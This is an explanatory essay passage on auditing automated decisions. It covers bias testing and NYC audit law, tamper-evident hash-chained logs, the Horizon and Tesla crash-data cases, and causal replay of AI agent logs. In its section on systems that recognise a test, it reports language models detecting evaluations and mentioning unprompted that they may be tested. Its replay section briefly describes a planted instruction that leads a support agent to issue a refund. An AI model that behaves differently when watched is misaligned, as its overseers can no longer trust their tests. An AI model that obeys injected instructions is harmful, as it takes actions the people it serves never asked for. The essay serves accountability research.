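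They also found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured, or more, so a tester who always puts the same group first will get a false result. One of their side tests seemed to show a racial gap of 0.32 points, but the gap fell to 0.01 once they corrected for differences between the applications paired with Black and White names in that sample.

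A test can also need a case that doesn't indicate any group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names and found that, for some résumés, one model scored Black, Hispanic and White candidates all below the nameless version, while another scored all three above it. Comparing the groups only with one another could miss this.

### New York's bias audits

New York City requires a form of outside testing. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers may not use such a tool without notifying candidates and having an independent auditor audit it for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the audit online.

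The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, without needing matched pairs. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 21 / 30 = 0.7. By a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. A low ratio may reflect a fault in the tool or a difference between the men and women who applied. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires only that employers publish the figures.

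Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for those figures in late 2023, as job seekers would. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether any of these is true of them, so two could use the same software and only one would owe an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

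Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had reason to publish selectively, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios, saying the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people.

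The city did little to check. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the department examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters never reached the department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to seek demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement in general from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff.

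None of this counts against testing as a method. New York let employers decide whether the law covered them and then failed to check the results they chose to publish.

### Untested inputs and features that go together

A tester learns only about the inputs they send. Suppose the lender's network penalises D only for people with less than a year in work, and the regulator's sample contains four of them. The overall gap would be too small to notice. If 1,000 randomly drawn pairs show no difference, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the address changes the decision in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 cases among applicants like those, but it has learned very little about any small group within the sample.

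Features that tend to go together cause a different problem. Suppose that most people in D belong to one ethnic minority. A tester who changes the applicant's stated ethnicity but not the address may find no effect, even though the penalty falls mainly on that minority. If the tester changes both, they will find an effect but will not know which change caused it.

Keita and colleagues used male and female versions of résumés that differed in names, titles and pronouns, but also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they separated these two kinds of difference on 300 résumés, the male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. A good part of the gap therefore came from wording, and people may disagree about whether to call that part discrimination.

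Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness, because Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent. In practice, another year in work would probably also raise the applicant's income, so the applicant may be closer to approval than the letter suggests.

### False answers

A regulator can run its own pairs, but an applicant usually has only the lender's letter. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that a single explanation cannot expose a provider that lies. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives some other reason. The provider decides with a discriminating model, then builds a substitute that ignores the forbidden feature but gives the same answer for this one person, and explains the substitute instead.

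The lender could easily do this. It refuses an applicant who scored 17 points, and then writes that applicants need 23 and this one had 22. Without the district, the points do add up to 22 (20 − 6 + 8), and a pass mark of 23 would have led to a refusal. The applicant can check every figure and find nothing wrong. A suitable substitute model always exists, if only because a model could refuse this one application and accept every other.

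An applicant can expose the lie by making further checks. Under the invented rule, an income of 42 would be enough. If the applicant's income rose to 42 and they applied again, they would score 18 under the real formula, and the lender would have to refuse again and invent another rule. A quicker check is to find someone across the district line with the same income, debts and years in work who got the loan with 22 points. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applications an incoherent pair, because they match in every legitimate feature but get different decisions. They prove that every discriminating model has at least one such pair and that a legitimate model has none.

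It can take many attempts to find a case where changing a sensitive feature changes the decision. In one study, researchers trained 30 neural networks on a public set of German credit records and swapped sensitive features between 50 of the people. Swapping employment, sex, age and foreign status together changed 4.25 per cent of decisions, while swapping sex alone changed 0.27 per cent. They estimated that a tester who kept finding nothing would need 160 pairs in the first case, and 2,555 in the second, to be 99 per cent confident that there was nothing to find. A provider can also block anyone who submits hundreds of nearly identical applications.

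### Systems that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the system treats test cases like real ones. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Language models may also respond differently to test cases than to real ones, even if no one has arranged for them to do so.

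Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked them what the request had been for. The models ranked all four candidates equal every time and, in their own words, called the request a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. They did both just as often when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the results don't show that they were hiding a preference. A tie may simply be the right answer for identical applications. Either way, this obvious test design did not measure whether the models had a preference.

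The researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and rotating the names so that each group got strong and weak applications equally often. Asked to describe the purpose in their own words, the models now called it a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time. When the researchers offered a set of possible purposes, the figure was 70 per cent, but it was 74 per cent for lists of applicants with no demographic contrast, so the models were picking up the answer from the options.

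Developers report similar difficulties with their own safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests of that model, warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises considering the results alongside its findings on whether the model was aware of being evaluated. When prompted to, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could distinguish tests for sabotage of research from data on real use. Opus 4.5 Preview also mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, in 12.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. These tests concerned misbehaviour, not decisions about loans or jobs, but they make it harder to assume that a model will behave the same way in any obvious test as it does in use.

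### Whether outside access is enough

Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need more than queries. They want auditors to have white-box access, which means being able to examine a model's weights and intermediate calculations and to retrain it. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the code, the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results.

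Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but cannot prove that none does without further assumptions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Conversations with it may turn up examples, but finding none proves little. An auditor who could look inside the model would have much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander if nothing in its internal state distinguished users who had revealed conservative views from those who had revealed liberal ones. Inside access also makes it easier to search for inputs that cause failures. Retraining a model on a few examples can bring out abilities that its developer has suppressed but not removed.

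Companies worry that auditors with this access would leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs, but Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a neural network learned in training, but that is also a reason to examine the weights.

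*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, because it works for every kind of model and lets the auditor measure how the system behaves in practice. It then examines when an auditor needs more access.

For district D, the minimum would probably be enough, because the complaint is that the lender treats two otherwise identical people differently, and a paired test measures that. Inside access is easier to justify when a regulator wants assurance that no small group suffers a penalty nobody has thought to test for. But Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, so inside access would not guarantee an answer either. Other researchers have since compared the two kinds of access experimentally.

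A test of today's network also can't show what happened to an applicant last March. The lender may have retrained the network since then, or the database may have supplied the wrong debts figure that day. The regulator can't learn which version of the network refused the applicant, or what figures that version received, by sending in more pairs now.

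## Logs that a court can rely on

If the lender kept a log, a judge could look up the March refusal and see which version of the network ran and what figure for debts it received. But the lender owns the log and may also be the defendant, so the judge needs some reason to believe the entry is the one the system wrote at the time of the refusal.

### What an entry should hold

Under the lender's original formula, the entry for the refused applicant might look like this:

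| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 10:42:07 | Which rules were in force? |
| Input | income 40, debts 6 (from the credit database), 4 years in work, district D | Did the model have the right figures? |
| Model version | formula 3.2, pass mark 20 | Which calculation ran? |
| Output | score 17, refused | Did the system follow its own rules? |
| Human override | none; no loan officer opened the case | Could a person have stopped it? |

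The log has to record the input the model received, which may differ from what the applicant typed. If the applicant had declared debts of 2 but the database supplied 6, the wrong figure led to the refusal, because the correct one would have given a passing score of 21. A log that stored only the application form would not show the error.

A version number is useful only if the lender keeps that version of the model. An expert can then rerun the logged figures through it and see whether the result is 17. If the model's output is partly random, the expert would also need the random settings. The override field should say "none" when nobody intervened, because a blank could also mean that the software failed to record an override. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a log can have all these fields and still be easy to alter.

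### Chaining the entries together

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the i-th entry and h(i) is its hash. A toy version of H is simple enough to check with a calculator. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, then adds 101 × income, 59 × debts and 23 × years in work, plus 7 if the applicant lives in D. The last three digits of the result are the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. A real chain would also cover the time, the version and the decision.

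Suppose someone at the lender wants to hide the deduction for D. They alter entry 2 to show the applicant living outside D, with debts of 11 instead of 6. The score is still 17 (20 − 11 + 8), so an expert who reran the formula on the forged figures would find nothing wrong.

| Entry | Income, debts, years, district | Score | Original hash | Recomputed after the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 8, 3, outside D | 23 | 591 | 591 |
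| 2 | 40, 6, 4, D (forged: 40, 11, 4, outside D) | 17 | 360 | 648 |
| 3 | 44, 5, 2, outside D | 21 | 105 | 761 |

For the true entry 2, the sum is 37 × 591 + 101 × 40 + 59 × 6 + 23 × 4 + 7 = 26,360, which gives 360. The forged figures give 648, so an auditor who recomputes the hash will see that it doesn't match the stored 360. If the forger replaces the stored 360 with 648, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose hash depended on 360. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

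The lender can do this because the hash function is public and a computer could rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds. Every hash in the new chain would be correct, so an auditor who saw only that chain could not tell that it had been rebuilt.

To prevent this, the lender has to sign the latest hash and give it to an outsider, such as the regulator or a timestamping service. The lender signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature stops the lender from later denying that the hash 105 was its own. It isn't enough by itself, because the lender could also sign 761. But if the regulator already holds a signed 105, it can tell that a chain ending in 761 is forged.

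A hash protects the log only once the lender has lodged it with someone outside the company. If the lender lodges one each midnight, someone could alter an entry made earlier that day without leaving a trace, as long as they did it before midnight. The lender can easily lodge hashes more often, since they are tiny and don't display the applicants' details.

The toy function has only a thousand possible hashes, so a forger could try different false figures until one set gave 360. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10 to the power of 77 possible hashes. Its designers intended that nobody could find two inputs with the same hash in a practical amount of time.

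### Checking one entry cheaply

The refused applicant may want to check that their own entry is in the log the regulator vouches for. With a simple chain, they would have to recompute every later link, which would mean seeing the details of everyone who applied after them. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries it works as follows:

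1. The lender hashes each entry separately, giving a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
3. It hashes ab and cd together to get the root, then signs the root and lodges it with the regulator.

The applicant can check entry 2 without seeing anyone else's figures. They need only the entry, the hashes a and cd, and the lodged root. They hash the entry to get b, combine it with a to get ab, and combine that with cd. If the result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the lender lodged the root.

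Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the check. For 1,048,576 entries the applicant needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses Merkle trees for this reason.

A dishonest lender could still keep two logs, filing the root of one with the regulator and giving the root of the other to the applicant. The applicant therefore has to get the root from the regulator, or compare the root the lender supplied with the regulator's copy.

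### What no seal can prove

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed an entry since the hash was recorded, but not that the entry was true when the system wrote it. The US Government Publishing Office, for example, puts a digital seal on its copy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) to attest that nobody has altered the document since the office released it. The judge signed the order in April and the seal dates from December 2025, so the seal doesn't cover the months in between. It also doesn't show whether the judge had the facts right.

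The lender could program its system to write debts of 11 into the log from the start, and every hash would match. The lender could also leave some applications out of the log. Numbering the entries reveals a later deletion, but not an application that never received a number.

To expose an omission, someone other than the lender must hold a record. The lender could be required to print the log entry's number and hash on each decision letter. An applicant whose letter matched nothing in the log could then prove that the lender had left the entry out or replaced it.

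### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

For years, Britain's Post Office relied on Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu that showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the convictions were based on evidence from Horizon and calls the affair one of the largest miscarriages of justice in modern English history. Computer Weekly reports that courts presumed Horizon's figures were accurate, and that a 2018 High Court case proved its errors had caused phantom losses. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

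A hash chain would have preserved the records of phantom losses unchanged. The High Court litigation also established that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, and a hash chain might have helped with that. Hashes lodged outside the company would have exposed a change to an old transaction, but not a new transaction that staff added under the branch's name, unless the log also recorded who had made it.

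The law made the errors harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. Its repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. To rebut this presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of faults in Horizon. Fujitsu and the Post Office were best placed to have that evidence, and the Post Office was also the accuser.

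The ministry asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It noted that making prosecutors prove every device worked could slow cases down. That concern is fair for breathalysers and text messages, but much less so when the only evidence of a theft is the output of one accounting system.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, has since tried to abolish the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Her earlier version, in the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* papers, would have brought back section 69. The House of Lords debated a redrafted version on 10 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). This version would remove the presumption and require court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. Among other routes, a court could admit the evidence if reasonably satisfied that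 it was reliable. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, supported the change, citing the Post Office scandal and the growing use of AI.

The presumption was still in force during that debate. The month before, a minister, Lord Stockwood, had said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

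If courts do have to be satisfied that a system is reliable, they will need more than a seal on its log. They would also need to know what faults the operator had already found and whether those faults could have affected the entry.

### Benavides v. Tesla

An accurate log is of no use to a court if the company that holds it can't or won't produce it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

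After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles a "snapshot" of what its systems were detecting, processing and commanding, and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers using identifiers for the car's computer and the trip, and had found no snapshot. It concluded that the car had never sent one.

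Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot immediately and Tesla's servers sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. The Florida Highway Patrol kept the car's computer until the plaintiffs obtained it in 2024.

The plaintiffs hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who worked from a forensic copy of the computer's contents. He found the snapshot within minutes; the car had marked it for deletion but not yet erased it. He said that Tesla had suggested switching the computer on to see what it held and that he had strongly opposed this. An expert witness for the plaintiffs explained that switching it on would start automatic processes, possibly including software updates, that could put the snapshot at risk.

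He also found the confirmation that Tesla had received the data. This served much the same purpose as a hash held by a third party, because it was a record outside Tesla's control showing that the snapshot had reached the company. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence. A Tesla software engineer had testified that someone at the company probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data. She called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot. She refused to declare Tesla the loser by default, partly because the plaintiffs had all the data three months before the trial.

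In a separate Florida case, about testing documents, a judge did find that Tesla had deliberately disregarded court orders. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the court issued orders in September and November 2023, and that Tesla produced 123,000 pages of reports and other material four days before a hearing in July 2025.

At the Benavides trial, both sides relied on the recovered snapshot. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. The car still planned a path straight through the SUV. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car failing to warn him that the road was ending. The snapshot could establish what the car had detected and when, but the jury had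 to decide how the car and its driver should have responded.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the plaintiffs' main arguments were that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant when it asked for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

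Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which covers the group's own brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

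Outsiders may not be able to recover a snapshot like this again. Greentheonly said that Tesla has tightened its controls over crash data and that he could not extract the snapshot if the same accident happened today.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

In a more recent crash, data from the car suggested that the driver was responsible. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through a junction where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing Marta Avila, a 76-year-old resident. The driver, Michael Butler, said the car was in self-driving mode, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July.

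The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), says that the driver had engaged Full Self Driving (Supervised), a Tesla system that is more advanced than Autopilot but still leaves the driver fully responsible. Electronic data recovered from the car indicated that he then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 per cent. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

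Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described the override publicly within days and said that the system was not engaged at the time of the crash, according to TTNews (2026). The NTSB wrote that the driver had engaged the system and then overridden it. Butler's statement about self-driving mode is therefore consistent with the accelerator data. A log that recorded only whether the system was on or off would have lost this distinction, so a car needs to record the system's status and the driver's actions separately.

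Security footage independently showed the car's path but not the pedal's position. A pedal reading also doesn't show why a driver pressed the pedal; the driver may have mistaken it for the brake, for example. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published the report.

### A flight recorder for robots

Both Tesla cases depended on equipment the manufacturer had designed for its own purposes. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka have argued since 2017 that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which they call an ethical black box. It would continuously record what a robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why the robot had harmed someone.

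A draft open standard for the recorder appeared in 2022. It covers social robots, which work among people in places such as homes and schools, and allows the recorder to be either a separate device or software. The recorder securely stores sensor data, the robot's control decisions, and the commands sent to its motors and other moving parts. The draft is a starting point for discussion and doesn't bind manufacturers.

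Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues have also used mock accidents to work out how an investigation should run, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an older woman collapsed at home. Her assistance robot should have called for help but did not. The recorder's data could show whether the robot failed to detect that she had stopped moving, detected it and decided not to call, or tried to call and failed to connect. Investigators would still have to ask who had set up the robot and whether anyone had told her what it could do.

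A mock accident can show whether investigators know how to use the data, but it can't show how a manufacturer would behave with a lawsuit at stake, because everyone involved in the exercise wants it to succeed. Aircraft recorders are valuable partly because independent investigators have the authority and equipment to read them. A common standard for robots would at least let investigators decode the data without the manufacturer.

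### Overwriting and keeping

A recorder in someone's home also captures their visitors, their habits and perhaps their illnesses. Bryson would overwrite such logs regularly, but how long to keep them depends on when people come forward. Benavides Leon's family sued two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs first requested the data two years after that. If Tesla and the car had both erased the data after a year, nobody could have recovered it.

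A robot could overwrite old data but save the last few minutes or hours whenever something goes wrong, as a Tesla saves a snapshot after a collision. This works for collisions and falls, which a machine can often detect, but it wouldn't work for the lender, because a refused loan looks like any other decision. The applicant may not suspect that the district affected the decision until years later, after talking to a neighbour or reading a newspaper report on refusals in D. The lender should therefore keep its entries at least until the time limit for a legal claim has passed.

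Deletion also has to work with the hash chain. If each link is computed from the full entry, erasing an entry makes its link impossible to check. The lender can instead hash each entry first and build the chain from those hashes, so that it can erase an entry, keep its hash, and still check every link.

But a hash alone may not hide the contents of the entry. With 200 possible incomes, 100 levels of debt, 50 lengths of work history and two kinds of address, there are only 2 million combinations. An ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the lender erases the number along with the entry.

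A deletion policy can also give a company an excuse for losing awkward evidence. The lender should set the deletion schedule before any dispute and suspend it for an applicant's entry as soon as the applicant complains. It should also log each deletion in the same chain, with the date and the rule that required it.

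## Finding the cause of an AI agent's decision from its logs

Suppose the lender replaces its score with an AI agent, a system in which a model takes a sequence of steps towards a goal. For each application, the agent fetches a credit report, looks up the employer, estimates what the applicant can afford, writes a recommendation and calls a program that files the decision. One refusal now leaves dozens of log entries. Sealing the entries can show that nobody has altered them since. But even a complete and accurate log doesn't show which step caused the refusal, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent looks up the wrong employer, it may underestimate the applicant's income several steps later and refuse the loan as a result.

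The step where an agent does damage is often not the step that caused it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to give a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund step only carried out the decision made in the step before it. Developers sometimes ask another language model to read the log and identify the step that caused the problem, but Shah reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task, was about 14 per cent. Newer models may do better, but reading a log still doesn't show what would have happened if one step had gone differently.

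### Rerunning the agent from one step

To find that out, an investigator can replay the run:

1. Pick a step and restore everything the agent had in front of it at that moment.
2. Change the step, either by letting the model choose again or by forcing a different action or search result.
3. Let the agent carry on to the end. Its choices are partly random, so repeat this many times.
4. Compare the outcomes with the original one, then do the same for the other steps.

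Suppose the agent refuses the applicant in only 20 of 100 reruns that start with the employer search, but in 98 of 100 that start just after it. The search probably caused the refusal. Under Shah's rule, the cause is the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance would.

*CausalFlow* (2026) tests a step by having a language model write several corrected versions of it and rerunning the agent from each one. The step counts as responsible if any correction turns failure into success. This test is useful to an engineer who wants to repair the agent, but less useful for assigning blame, because an unusually good correction late in the run might make up for an earlier mistake. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) also argues for actually running the alternative, and proposes a standard for reporting the results.

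Sometimes a failure requires more than one mistake. An agent might issue a refund only if it misreads the order and also skips a check. An investigator who corrects only one mistake at a time will find each fully responsible, because correcting either one prevents the refund. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the combinations of other steps that the investigator could hold fixed. In a constructed test where two mistakes caused a failure only together, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned an irrelevant third step about zero.

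### Fresh randomness or the original randomness

Changing an irrelevant early step and rerunning the later ones can seem to change the outcome, because the step that matters may come out differently by chance. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, distinguishes rerunning with fresh randomness, where every later step draws new random numbers, from rerunning with fixed randomness, where every later step reuses the numbers it drew in the original run. With fixed randomness, a later step acts differently only if the change altered its input.

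Mahale compares them on a chain of four steps. With labels from the lender added, it works like this:

1. The agent picks a short greeting (0) or a long one (1) at random. The greeting has no effect on the loan.
2. It retrieves a credit report, which is equally likely to be bad (0) or good (1).
3. It lays out its notes as a list (0) or a table (1), again at random and with no effect.
4. It files a recommendation against the loan (0) or for it (1). To do this it draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.9, the recommendation follows the credit report. Otherwise it is the opposite.

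The applicant gets a share of the loan equal to 0.5 × report + 0.5 × recommendation. In the original run, the agent picked a short greeting, retrieved a good report, made a table and drew 0.770, so it recommended the loan and the applicant got all of it, a share of 1. A step's effect is the average share across the reruns minus the original share.

With fresh randomness, choosing the greeting again means that the agent also retrieves a new report, which is good only half the time, so the recommendation is favourable half the time. The average share falls to 0.5, which gives the greeting an effect of −0.50. Choosing the report again gives the same effect. Choosing the layout again keeps the good report but lets the agent file a new recommendation, so the average share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and the effect is −0.05.

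With fixed randomness, changing the greeting has no effect, because the agent retrieves the same report and draws 0.770 again. A new report is bad half the time, and the agent, still drawing 0.770, then follows it and grants nothing, so the average share is 0.5.

| Step | Actual role | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | none | −0.50 | 0 |
| Credit report | decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
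| Layout | none | −0.05 | 0 |
| Recommendation | mostly follows the report | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that, with fresh randomness, the greeting and the report get the same effect on every run of this chain, so an investigator couldn't tell them apart by looking for large effects.

Keeping the random draw fixed can also miss a step that matters. In about one run in ten, the draw is 0.9 or more and the agent recommends the opposite of what the report suggests. Suppose the report was good and the recommendation negative, so the applicant got half the loan. If the investigator changes the report to bad and keeps the same draw, the recommendation becomes positive and the applicant still gets half. The decisive step then has a measured effect of exactly zero, even though a bad report would have left the applicant with nothing if the recommendation had been held negative.

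The effects would not cancel exactly if the report and the recommendation had different weights. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the effect of the report on such a run would be +0.1, which is small and the opposite of what someone would expect if they assumed a good report helps the applicant. An investigator who finds no effect therefore can't conclude that a step was harmless.

Zeros also appear when the agent always makes the same choice at a step. If it refuses anyone with debts above 10, letting it choose again produces the same refusal every time, so the step gets a zero even though the rule decided the case. Mahale proposes reporting how often choosing again changed the step. If it never did, the investigator hasn't measured the step's effect and needs to force a different action.

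### Two rules that name different steps

Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain and compared its results with the step that had the largest effect under fixed randomness. Shah's rule selected the recommendation in all 60 runs, because the agent could still have filed a different one and no later step could change the result. The credit report had the largest effect in 52 runs. In the other eight, the recommendation had the largest effect, because it had gone against the report and the report's effect had cancelled to zero. The two methods therefore agreed only in runs where the effect measurement missed the report's influence.

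Mahale doesn't call either rule wrong, because Shah's rule identifies the point at which the outcome became settled, while the other identifies the step whose own action made the difference. If an outside agency supplied the credit report and the lender built the filing program, then in a dispute one rule would point to the agency and the other to the lender. A company that chose its rule after seeing both results could usually find one that pointed to someone else, so it should have to name the rule beforehand.

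All these results come from a constructed chain, not a deployed system. Mahale also published a plan for checking whether ordinary monitoring tools identify the steps that cause decisions, but had no live, regulated system to run it on. Real agents take more steps and make messier decisions, so nobody knows how often the two rules would disagree about them. The chain does prove that the two rules can disagree even when every step is in the log and everyone knows how the system works.

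### One prompt, eighty answers

Replay also assumes that an unchanged run would give the same result twice. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 said that the physicist was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

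The difference came from how busy the server was. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can matter. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference like this can determine which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. An agent might then run a different search or use a different tool.

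He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the size of the group, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its own version. That version can also repeat runs at temperatures above zero if the operator keeps the number that started each random sequence. Neither the slowdown nor the engineering seems prohibitive for decisions as important as loans, but a lender that rents a model on another company's servers can't make the change itself.

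Even the repaired calculations may give different results on a different chip or software version. An investigator should therefore rerun the original several times before changing anything, to see how much the outcome varies. Mahale would not report any effect smaller than that variation.

### What the log has to record

The log of a formula needed little more than the inputs, the version and the result. Mahale sets out twelve requirements for the log of an agent, most of which come down to recording:

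- the order of the steps, what kind of step each one was, and which earlier output it used;
- the full input and output of every step;
- the rule that turned the last step into a decision, and its version;
- where each random number came from, in a form that lets a rerun use the same one;
- the probabilities the model gave to its options when it chose;
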